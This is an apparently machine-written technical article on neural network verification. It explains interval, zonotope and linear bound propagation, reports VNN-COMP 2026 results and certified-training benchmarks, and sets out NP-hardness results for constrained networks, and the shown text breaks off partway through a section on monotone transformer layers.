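# Can constraining some parts of a neural network make the whole network verifiable?

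## What is neural network verification, and what would make it tractable?

Neural network verification means proving that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a given set. Such a proof covers the infinitely many inputs that testing would never reach, so verification appeals to engineers who want to use networks in aircraft, medical equipment or power systems. But for an ordinary network, a proof can take too long to be practical.

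One proposed way to make verification tractable is to change the network instead of the proof method. A designer can build a layer so that its outputs never fall when its inputs rise, so that small differences in input cannot become large differences in output, or so that its outputs are convex (bowl-shaped) functions of its inputs. Such constraints limit what a network can learn, so a designer might apply them to only some layers. Whether this makes the whole network easier to verify depends on the constraint, the surrounding layers, and what "easier" means.

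### Networks, input sets and margins

Proofs about programs go back at least to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a small routine always computes the factorial of its input. Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can prove a network always recognises cats correctly, because there is no mathematical definition of a cat picture. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties. For example, they might prove that a network that advises pilots on avoiding collisions recommends a right turn whenever another aircraft approaches from the left.

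The simplest networks to reason about are feed-forward ReLU networks, in which numbers pass through a series of layers without looping back. Each layer first applies an affine map, which multiplies the layer's inputs by fixed weights and adds fixed constants. It then applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to each result, so negative numbers become zero and positive ones stay the same. In a classifier, the last layer usually omits the ReLU and produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

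A verification problem combines such a network with an input set and an output property. The most studied property is local robustness. For an image that the network classifies correctly, each pixel value may move up or down by at most some small amount ε. The resulting input set is a box, meaning that each coordinate has its own independent lower and upper limits. The network is robust on the box if the correct class has the highest score everywhere in it. This can be expressed with a single number, the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. Robustness holds if the margin over every rival stays positive throughout the box. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues write the general problem the same way in *Clip-and-Verify*, asking whether any x in a given set S makes f(x) ≤ 0. Such an x is a counterexample, and the property holds if none exists.

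A toy network has one input x, two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and two classes, A and B. Class A always scores 1.5, and class B scores the sum of the two hidden neurons. The margin of A over B is therefore 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1.5 − |x|. On the box from −1 to 1, the smallest margin is 0.5, so the network is robust there. The box from −2 to 2 contains a counterexample at x = 2, where the margin is −0.5.

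### Sound methods, complete methods and branch-and-bound

Nobody can find the answer for a real network by inspection like that. The alternative that needs little compute is to bound each neuron separately and combine the bounds. On the box from −1 to 1, each hidden neuron of the toy network lies between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, even though the property is true. It allows for both neurons reaching 1 at the same time, which can't happen for any single x.

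A method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it also settles every case given enough time. The fast calculation is sound but not complete, because it can only return "unknown" on this box. Its imprecision also reduces the certified radius, the largest input change for which a method proves that the decision does not change. Around x = 0, the fast bound on the margin is 1.5 − 2ε, which is positive only while ε is below 0.75, although the decision actually holds up to 1.5.

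Albarghouthi divides verification methods into complete and approximate ones. Complete methods translate the network and the property into a system of constraints and solve it. Approximate methods push a whole set of inputs through the network at once, which is faster but less precise. There are also probabilistic verifiers. *NLP verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) classifies these as unsound because they have a very small chance, typically 0.01%, of giving a wrong answer.

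Most leading tools use branch-and-bound to achieve completeness with bounds that take little compute. In the version that Zhou and colleagues describe, the verifier starts by computing a bound over the full input box. If that bound settles whether the property holds, the verifier stops. Otherwise, it splits the box, bounds each piece, and continues until it has proved the property on every piece or found a counterexample. The toy network needs only one split, at x = 0. On the right-hand piece, ReLU(−x) is always zero, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 0 = 0.5. By symmetry, the same bound holds on the left-hand piece.

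A verifier can also split on a neuron, treating negative and positive inputs to its ReLU as separate cases. The ReLU is linear in each case. Once the verifier has fixed the state of every neuron, the network is a single affine map on each piece, and linear programming finds its exact minimum there. The procedure must end because there are finitely many neurons, which makes it complete.

Splitting may take a long time. A neuron needs no split if its input keeps the same sign over the whole box, but k undecided neurons can produce up to 2^k pieces, so thirty can produce more than a billion. Zhou and colleagues call this growth the bottleneck. Their method reuses information from earlier bounds to discard pieces sooner, and it removed up to 96% of the subproblems on one set of control tasks.

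### What a transformer adds

Language models and many recent vision models are transformers, which contain operations that a plain ReLU network lacks. A transformer first cuts its input into tokens (pieces of text, or square patches of an image) and turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has two main sublayers, attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token on its own.

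For attention, the model multiplies each token's vector by three fixed matrices to get a query, a key and a value. With these stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, and with d standing for the length of a key, the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V.

The product QKᵀ scores every token's query against every token's key. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in the same row, giving positive weights that add up to 1. Each token's output is the average of all the values, using those weights. If a token's scaled scores for two tokens are 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. Models usually run several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

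The feed-forward sublayer is a small network that applies an affine map, an activation function such as ReLU, and another affine map. A residual connection adds each sublayer's input x to its output F(x), giving x + F(x). Blocks also contain normalisation, most often layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a token's vector and divides by its standard deviation.

Unlike a ReLU network, whose weights are constants, a transformer multiplies and divides input-dependent quantities by one another. Attention multiplies queries by keys and the resulting weights by values, and layer normalisation divides by a number that changes with the input. Splitting the problem more finely never makes these operations exactly linear, so the argument that branch-and-bound must end no longer applies. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper on proving claims about the internal workings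 of transformers, states that complete methods scale poorly to attention layers.

Proofs about text are also harder to interpret. Every point in a box around an image is an image, but almost all the points in a box around a sentence's embedding correspond to no sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. They found that small regions around an embedding were easy to verify but contained few other sentences, while larger regions contained more sentences but were harder to verify. A high rate of successful proofs on text can therefore mean very little unless we know what the regions contain.

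### Monotone, Lipschitz-bounded and convex layers

A layer is monotone if raising any of its inputs never lowers any of its outputs. For example, the function 2x₁ + 3x₂ is monotone, and moving from (1, 1) to (2, 1) raises it from 5 to 7.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For the function 3x, it is 3, since inputs 0.1 apart give outputs 0.3 apart. For a function of several variables, the constant depends on the distance measure used. Every ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant, so calling a layer Lipschitz-bounded is informative only if the designer has set a small limit in advance.

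A layer is convex if each of its outputs is a convex function of its inputs. A function is convex if the line segment joining any two points on its graph never falls below the graph. For example, x² is convex. At x = 1 it equals 1, while the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 4) has height 2.

ReLU satisfies all three definitions. It never falls, it never increases the distance between two inputs, and its graph bends only upwards. In an ordinary network, the affine maps between the ReLUs break these properties. For example, the neuron ReLU(−x) in the toy network falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from −1 to 0, because its weight is −1. Designers who want one of these properties therefore mostly work on the weights.

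### Three meanings of "tractable"

In the strictest sense, taken from complexity theory, verification is tractable for a class of networks if it can be done exactly in polynomial time. This means that some algorithm correctly settles every verification problem in the class, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Verification is NP-hard for neural networks in general, and *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites this to explain why the tools that scale are usually sound but incomplete. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. However, NP-hardness describes the worst case, and a particular trained network may be far from it.

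A second meaning is that bounds that are quick to compute are also tight enough to prove useful properties. How tight they must be depends on the margin. If the true minimum is 5, a lower bound of 1 is enough, but if the true minimum is 0.01, the bound must be off by less than 0.01. Proving robustness alone is not enough, because a network that gives every input the same class is trivially robust but useless.

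Engineers tend to use "tractable" in a more practical sense, to mean that proofs finish on networks of the size people use. Memory can be as much of an obstacle to this as mathematics. Standard implementations of the fast bounding algorithms keep all the weights and bounding coefficients on a single graphics processor, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, identify that as the practical limit. They spread the load over several processors with two techniques borrowed from the training of large models. This doesn't reduce worst-case complexity, and it doesn't necessarily make any bound tighter.

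A network can be tractable in one of these senses and not in another. The toy network is trivial to solve exactly, but the bounds that are quick to compute are loose. An algorithm can also run in polynomial time and still be far too slow for a network with a billion neurons.

All three differ from resistance to attack. If an attack program searches a box and finds no counterexample, the network may be robust there, or the search may have been too weak. A constraint that makes attacks fail more often improves a test result, but it may not make a proof any easier.

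### What verifiers can handle in 2026

The best evidence of what verification tools can do now comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for giving up, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the latest round.

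α,β-CROWN won. It combines branch-and-bound with linear bounds computed on a graphics processor, and it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, a new tool that its developers wrote in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code, came a close second. The winner's results on six of the benchmarks show how much its performance varied.

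| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Input values that vary | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | Fully connected | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet16 | Convolutional | 138 million | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional, residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | Convolutional, residual | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
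| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | Includes vision transformer layers | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| ViT | Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner had no trouble with the largest network in the table and the most trouble with the ViT networks, which are roughly 1,800 times smaller. Transformer layers don't always make verification hard either, since LinearizeNN has them and α,β-CROWN settled every instance. The likely reason is that only four of LinearizeNN's input values vary, so a tool can cut the input box into small pieces. With 3,072 varying inputs, halving each range just once would produce 2^3072 pieces.

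The way a network is written can affect how hard it is to verify, even when its behaviour stays the same. The benchmark Relusplitter rewrites existing networks so that they compute the same function with more undecided ReLUs. The two leading tools still settled all 120 instances, but PyRAT, which came third overall, settled 94. This gives some reason to hope that building a network differently could also make proofs easier.

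Training a network for verifiability helps, but it lowers the network's accuracy. Six convolutional networks in the 2026 competition came from certified training, a family of methods that optimize a network's provable bounds during training. One of them, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset for pixel changes of up to 2/255, classified 83.54% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.04%. The network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255 classified only 57.19% correctly, with 35.49% certified. Even with 1,000 seconds for each property, 2,994 of 60,000 verification runs on the six networks timed out, including 14.33% of the runs on one network.

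The ViT benchmark is the competition's main test of transformers with many varying inputs. Its two vision transformers, with two and three layers, classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The proposers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is a fixed affine map in a finished network, so the verifier doesn't have to handle a division. They allowed each pixel value to change by 1/255. They also removed images for which a strong attack found a counterexample or a basic bound was already enough for a proof, which left 200 cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN proved 125 of them. A year later it proved 123.

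One tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 cases in 2026. That would be a large advance, but the benchmark can't confirm it, because its proposers filtered out nearly all cases with counterexamples. A faulty tool that declared every case robust would score just as well, and the proposers warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. On the CIFAR-100 networks, which have no attention, it proved 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. Until somebody checks ACT's ViT proofs, 123 is the safer figure.

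A verification method can be sound on paper while the software that implements it gives wrong answers. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and in 2025 the organisers saw counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. Ladner and colleagues list one wrong answer even for α,β-CROWN, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

Verification is still very far from handling the transformers in everyday use. Zhou and colleagues calculate that for a vision transformer with about 76,000 parameters, using linear programming to tighten the upper and lower bounds of every neuron would require solving 152,000 linear programs for each subproblem in a branch-and-bound search. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has about 124 million parameters.

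## How do interval, zonotope and linear bounds work, and where do they lose precision?

Linear programming is too slow to run on every neuron of a large network, so verifiers mostly rely on bounds that need only matrix multiplications. Intervals need the least computation, while zonotopes and linear bounds need more but are often tighter. All three can lose precision, and a designer who hopes to make a network verifiable by constraining some of its layers needs to know where.

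### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) pushes a box through the network one layer at a time. A box has a centre c and a radius r, a vector that holds half the box's width in each coordinate. An affine layer Wx + b turns it into a new box with

centre Wc + b and radius |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. IBP needs the absolute values because an input with weight −3 widens the output range just as much as an input with weight 3. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so it turns the interval from l to u into the interval from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). The same end-point rule works for other increasing activation functions, such as the sigmoid and tanh, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes.

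These rules take little computation. IBP multiplies two vectors by each weight matrix, compared with one in an ordinary pass. Even when the weights are also uncertain, interval operations take at most four times as much computation as ordinary ones, according to *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), which bounds how far a network's weights can vary during training.

For a single affine layer or a single ReLU layer, IBP turns a box into the smallest box that contains every possible output. The trouble starts when layers follow one another. Suppose a network consists of two affine layers with no added constants, both with the matrix

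W₁ = W₂ = [[1, 1], [1, −1]],

and that the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer computes the sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂. The second layer adds and subtracts those two results, which gives 2x₁ and 2x₂. Each output therefore lies between −2 and 2, a radius of 2.

IBP correctly finds a radius of 2 for both the sum and the difference. It then treats them as independent, so the second layer gives each output a radius of 4. Tightness, the width of the best possible box divided by the width of the IBP box, is 2/4 = 0.5. The first output could reach 4 only if the sum and the difference both equaled 2, which requires x₁ = 2, outside the box.

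The general cause is visible in a formula that Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove for networks made only of linear layers. With two layers, it is

true radius = |W₂W₁|r, IBP radius = |W₂||W₁|r.

In the example, W₂W₁ has 2 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, because 1 × 1 and 1 × (−1) cancel. The product |W₂||W₁| has 2 in every position. IBP takes absolute values before it multiplies, so terms of opposite sign cannot cancel.

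### Zonotopes

A zonotope avoids this problem because it expresses every coordinate using the same noise terms, each ranging from −1 to 1. In the example, x₁ = e₁ and x₂ = e₂. The first layer gives e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂, and the second gives 2e₁ and 2e₂. The radius is 2, which is exact. An affine layer only multiplies and adds the coefficients, so a zonotope loses no precision through any number of consecutive affine layers.

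ReLU does cause a loss. If a neuron's input z stays positive, the zonotope passes through unchanged, and if z stays negative, the output is zero. When z ranges from a negative l to a positive u, the graph of ReLU has a bend, which no zonotope can match. The rule that Albarghouthi presents encloses the graph in a parallelogram with slope λ = u/(u − l). It replaces ReLU(z) with

λz + η + ηe, where η = u(1 − λ)/2,

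and e is a new noise term. Every undecided neuron adds one such term.

Now place a ReLU layer between the two matrices. The hidden neurons become h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the first output is h₁ + h₂. Both ReLU inputs range from −2 to 2, so λ and η are both 0.5, and the zonotope gives

h₁ = 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ + 0.5 + 0.5e₃,
h₂ = 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂ + 0.5 + 0.5e₄.

Their sum is e₁ + 1 + 0.5e₃ + 0.5e₄, which ranges from −1 to 3. The true range is 0 to 2, and IBP gives 0 to 4. The zonotope's interval is as wide as IBP's, and it includes negative values, which a sum of two ReLUs can never take. A zonotope is not always tighter than a box, but a verifier can compute both and keep the overlap, which here is 0 to 3. The loss of precision also depends on the quantity being bounded. For the second output, h₁ − h₂, both methods give the exact range, −2 to 2.

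The bend can be enclosed in more than one way. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses the same first layer and the same sum, but with inputs between 0 and 1, so only one neuron is undecided. Its taller parallelogram gives an output range of 0 to 3, while Albarghouthi's rule gives 0 to 2.5 for the same network. Both enclosures are sound, and the true range is 0 to 2.

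A zonotope takes more computation as its number of noise terms grows, because each term adds a vector that every matrix must multiply. A small colour photograph in which all 3,072 values can vary starts with 3,072 noise terms, whereas IBP needs only one radius vector. Albarghouthi notes that implementers occasionally eliminate some noise terms to keep the method fast, which loses more precision.

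### Linear bounds and back-substitution

CROWN and DeepPoly, two closely related methods, place each undecided ReLU between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line can have any slope α from 0 to 1. DeepPoly picks 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines. α,β-CROWN, the competition winner, instead searches for slopes that tighten the final bound.

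The verifier then works backwards from the output. It replaces each hidden neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, and then replaces the ReLU's input with the affine formula that produced it. It repeats these two steps until only the network's inputs remain, and then inserts the limits of the input box. This procedure, called back-substitution, multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so terms can cancel.

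In the example with ReLUs, each upper line is 0.5z + 1. Adding the two gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

With α = 0, the lower bound is 0, so the result is 0 to 3. With α = 1, the lower bound is 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. Both slopes leave the same area between the lines here, so DeepPoly's rule does not favor the better choice, α = 0.

The lines depend on l and u, so the verifier must first bound the inputs of every hidden neuron. It does this by repeating the back-substitution for each layer, which takes on the order of L²n³ operations for L layers of n neurons, compared with Ln² for IBP. CROWN-IBP is a compromise that uses IBP for the hidden neurons and back-substitution only for the output.

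The triangle relaxation is tighter still. It keeps the upper line and both of the extreme lower lines, ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z. Together these lines form a triangle, the smallest convex region that contains the graph of a single ReLU. Finding the best bound these triangles allow requires solving a linear program.

### Relaxing neurons one at a time

In the example, even the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 3, while the true maximum is 2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both ReLU inputs equal 1. The triangle allows an output of 1.5 from each neuron, so the sum can reach 3. A multi-neuron relaxation bounds both neurons together. It can add the constraint h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2, which holds everywhere in the box, and so recover the exact range.

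| Method | Range of h₁ + h₂ | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0 to 2 | Up to exponentially many cases in general |
| IBP | 0 to 4 | Two vectors per matrix |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | One vector per noise term |
| Linear bounds with α = 0 | 0 to 3 | One back-substitution for every layer |
| Triangle relaxation | 0 to 3 | A linear program |
| Joint relaxation of both neurons | 0 to 2 | Constraints on groups of neurons |

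Joint constraints can help even when only one neuron is undecided. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives the example of a network that computes the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1 as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 on the network's output, while a relaxation that also relates the ReLU's output to x₂ gives the exact maximum of 1.

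Researchers have studied which functions each relaxation can bound exactly when the network's designer is free to choose the weights. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) considers functions of one variable whose graphs consist of straight pieces. It proves that DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can exactly bound all the convex ones, and that multi-neuron relaxations can exactly bound all of them with a single layer. With two or more variables, single-neuron relaxations cannot exactly bound even some simple functions, such as the larger of two numbers.

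Mao, Zhang and Vechev prove that a convex relaxation that handles one layer at a time can give inexact bounds, however many neurons it groups together. In one of their examples, the first part of a network maps a box to a region that contains the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) but not their midpoint, (1, 1). Any convex set that contains the first two points must also contain the midpoint. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is 0 at the midpoint but at least 1 at every point in the region. Any such relaxation therefore gives a lower bound of 0 or less.

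Scaling the weights can make the error arbitrarily large. Treating several layers jointly doesn't remove the problem. If each group can cover only a fixed fraction of the layers, short of all of them, one can insert layers that change nothing between the two parts until no group links them. All the proofs were checked in the proof assistant Lean.

Two of their positive results are relevant to building networks for verification. The first is that, for any ReLU network and convex input region with flat sides, another network computes the same function there and makes the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation exact. The construction isn't practical, because it adds layers that clip the output to its true range, and finding that range is the original problem. The second is that, in the worst case, branch-and-bound never needs more pieces with the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation than with a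 single-neuron relaxation, and for some networks it needs exponentially fewer than with DeepPoly. Each piece takes longer to bound, so the proof isn't necessarily faster.

### How tight are boxes in real networks?

Tightness is 0.5 in the two-matrix example, but it is much lower in ordinary networks. Before training, a network's weights are random and equally likely to be positive or negative. When a neuron adds d terms with random signs, most of them cancel and the total grows roughly as √d. IBP adds their absolute values, and that total grows as d. For two linear layers with d neurons between them, Mao and colleagues prove that the expected width of the true box divided by that of the IBP box falls in proportion to 1/√d. At d = 500, this ratio is about 0.056.

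Adding depth loosens the bounds faster than adding width. With L layers, the same ratio is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. Six layers of 500 neurons would have a tightness of at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. Starting with smaller weights doesn't change the ratio, because it shrinks the true box and the IBP box by the same factor. For two-layer ReLU networks with many neurons, the ratio is about √2 times higher, but it falls with width in the same way. In measurements on convolutional ReLU networks, tightness fell polynomially with width and exponentially with depth, as predicted.

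Training can recover much of this lost precision. Certified training lowers an upper bound on the worst loss anywhere in a box around each training example. When IBP computes that bound, training can lower it by finding weights that make the IBP bounds tighter. Mao and colleagues prove that IBP training increases tightness under some conditions on linear networks. In their experiments on a small ReLU network, tightness reached 0.98 when the training boxes were large enough.

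They also compared training methods on a four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 2/255. They used a local version of tightness, which is exact for very small boxes. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which is not certified training, searches each box for a damaging input and trains on it. IBP-R uses IBP only as a mild penalty, and SABR applies IBP to a smaller box around an input that an attack has found.

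| Training method | Accuracy | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.2% | 0.001 | Not reported |
| IBP-R | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| SABR | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| IBP | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves robustness. The IBP-R accuracies come from earlier work, so small differences mean little. IBP training made the boxes hundreds of times tighter than PGD training did, but it lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points. It also had the lowest certified accuracy of the three certified methods. High tightness restricts the weights, mainly their signs, so severely that the network has trouble learning the task. The final proofs came from a branch-and-bound verifier, which can prove robustness where IBP alone fails.

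The same study found that certified training benefited from wider networks but not deeper ones. Accuracy under IBP on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell. Doubling the width of a standard seven-layer network raised SABR's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62.84% to 63.28%. This gain is small, but similar to the gain from several years of new training methods.

### Certified training since 2023

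Training with tighter bounds has so far usually produced worse networks than training with looser ones. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) attributes this to the loss that tighter bounds produce, which is less smooth and can jump when the weights change slightly, making gradient-based training harder. The most successful methods, including SABR and MTL-IBP, instead combine IBP with attacks. MTL-IBP minimises a weighted sum of the IBP loss and the loss on an input found by PGD. These methods give up soundness during training, but the certificates remain valid because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately.

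*CTBENCH* retrained the leading methods under the same conditions, with the same seven-layer design. The results show how large the gap can be between resisting attacks and being provably robust. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 91.27% accuracy and PGD training reached 88.67%. Strong attacks with changes of up to 2/255 failed on 72.41% of the test images for the PGD-trained network, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. For the MTL-IBP network, attacks failed on slightly fewer images, 67.69%, but the verifier certified 64.41%.

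A single pair of accuracies can be misleading because every method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, therefore ran three automated searches of 100 trials each to map each method's trade-off. The table shows results from *CTBENCH* beside points that the researchers chose from their own trade-off curves for comparison. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy.

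| Pixel change | Method | Mao and colleagues (*CTBENCH*) | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 67.49%, 55.99% | 69.18%, 55.99% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60%, 57.11% | 76.33%, 60.94% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 77.86%, 63.61% | 80.15%, 64.44% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82%, 64.41% | 79.87%, 64.54% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.51%, 35.28% | 50.98%, 35.35% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25%, 32.59% | 52.47%, 34.41% |
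| 8/255 | SABR | 52.71%, 35.34% | 56.06%, 34.26% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28%, 35.41% | 54.18%, 35.27% |

For small changes, the newer methods are clearly better than plain IBP. At 8/255, plain IBP, introduced in 2018, still certifies about as many images as anything that came later, and every method loses more than a third of an ordinary network's accuracy. There was more progress on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. For changes of up to 1/255, better settings raised MTL-IBP's accuracy from 35.97% to 39.75% and its certified accuracy from 27.73% to 30.67%. An ordinary network of the same design reaches 47.96% accuracy.

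Even these figures somewhat overstate how well the methods perform, because Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings using the test images. They did this to stay comparable with earlier work, but they call the practice clearly problematic. When they used separate validation images for CIFAR-10 instead, every method did worse at 2/255.

Some of the accuracy loss may be unavoidable for proofs that use IBP alone. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, study points spaced two units apart on a line, with alternating labels. They prove that if the regions around the points touch, IBP cannot certify all the regions for even three points, whatever the size of the ReLU network. If there are gaps between the regions, IBP can certify some networks, but a network with one hidden layer still fails once there are enough points, such as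 nine points with a radius of 0.5 around each.

The theorem is limited evidence about image classifiers. Real images of different classes may lie far apart compared with a change of 2/255, and earlier theorems show that for any continuous function, some network approximates it with IBP bounds as accurate as one likes. The theorem also doesn't limit verifiers that go beyond IBP, including those that produced the certified accuracies in the table.

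A network with loose IBP bounds can still have high certified accuracy. On the small input changes that *CTBENCH* tested, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest tightness, close to 0 for the best ones. On larger changes there was no clear relation. Certified training must therefore also help the verifier in some other way, and one likely way is that it leaves fewer undecided neurons to split. On MNIST's handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, IBP training left about a third as many undecided neurons as EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training.

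Successful proofs also tend to finish quickly. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit for each CIFAR-10 image from 1,000 seconds to 100, the best trade-offs stayed the same. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the total verification time fell from 1,311 hours to 208.

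## Does constraining some layers make exact verification easier in the worst case?

Constraining some layers does not make exact verification easier in the worst case. The problem stays NP-hard when a transformer's feed-forward sublayers are monotone, when every layer of a network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and, for some properties, even when the whole network is convex. A short reduction proves each result by turning any instance of a known hard problem into a verification problem for a constrained network, so a fast exact verifier for such networks would also solve the hard problem quickly.

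### Why ordinary ReLU networks are hard

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to the property being verified is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. A proof that none exists has to cover every input in the box. Unless NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt, some robust networks have no proof short enough to check in polynomial time.

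The maximum cut problem gives a compact way to see the hardness. The task is to split the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups, and finding the best split is NP-hard. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, describes a network with one input per node, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons per link. Its output is

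g(x) = sum over all links i–j of ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) = sum over all links of |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

If every input is 0 or 1, g counts the links between the nodes at 0 and the nodes at 1. Values in between can't raise the maximum, because g is convex in each input when the others are fixed, and a convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends. Each input in turn can therefore be moved to 0 or 1 without lowering g, so the maximum of g over the box is the size of the largest cut. For a triangle, that is 2. A verifier that could decide whether g stays below k would also decide whether the graph has a cut with at least k links.

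Sälzer and Lange showed in 2021 that exact verification is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Froese, Grillo and Skutella proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) that this holds for every input set with some volume, so the difficulty does not come from choosing an awkward set.

Exact verification is also hard for narrow networks if they are deep. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues proved in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) that it is NP-complete for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and four neurons per layer. They encode n true-or-false values as base-4 digits of the input, with 1 for true and 3 for false, and the network reads the digits one at a time. An extra part of the network outputs zero only near the 2^n valid encodings, which stops other inputs from passing as solutions. The question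 remains open for widths 2 and 3. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) extends the hardness result to some smooth activation functions at width 6, where even approximating the worst-case output to within a certain fixed error is NP-hard.

Exact verification takes polynomial time if both the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed. A network with d inputs and H hidden layers of n neurons has at most on the order of n^(Hd) linear pieces, and a verifier can check them one by one. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that essentially no faster method exists in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems need exponential time. With one hidden layer of 50 neurons, two inputs give about 2,500 pieces, but an image with 3,072 varying values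 makes the method impractical.

### Monotone layers

Suppose a designer gives every feed-forward sublayer of a transformer non-negative weights, which makes it monotone, and leaves attention unconstrained. Consider a model without normalisation and an input with a single token, whose vector is h. Softmax over one score gives a weight of 1, so the queries and keys have no effect and attention returns Ah, where A is a fixed matrix. With the residual connection, the attention sublayer computes (I + A)h, where I is the identity matrix. Since A is unconstrained, I + A can be any matrix.

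The feed-forward sublayer computes h + W₂ReLU(W₁h + b), where W₁ and W₂ have no negative entries. The constants in b can have either sign, because adding a constant doesn't affect monotonicity. Such a transformer can reproduce one layer of any ReLU network in three steps:

1. The attention sublayer computes each neuron's weighted sum, with weights of any sign, and stores it in a coordinate hᵢ. It also sets a spare coordinate to 0.
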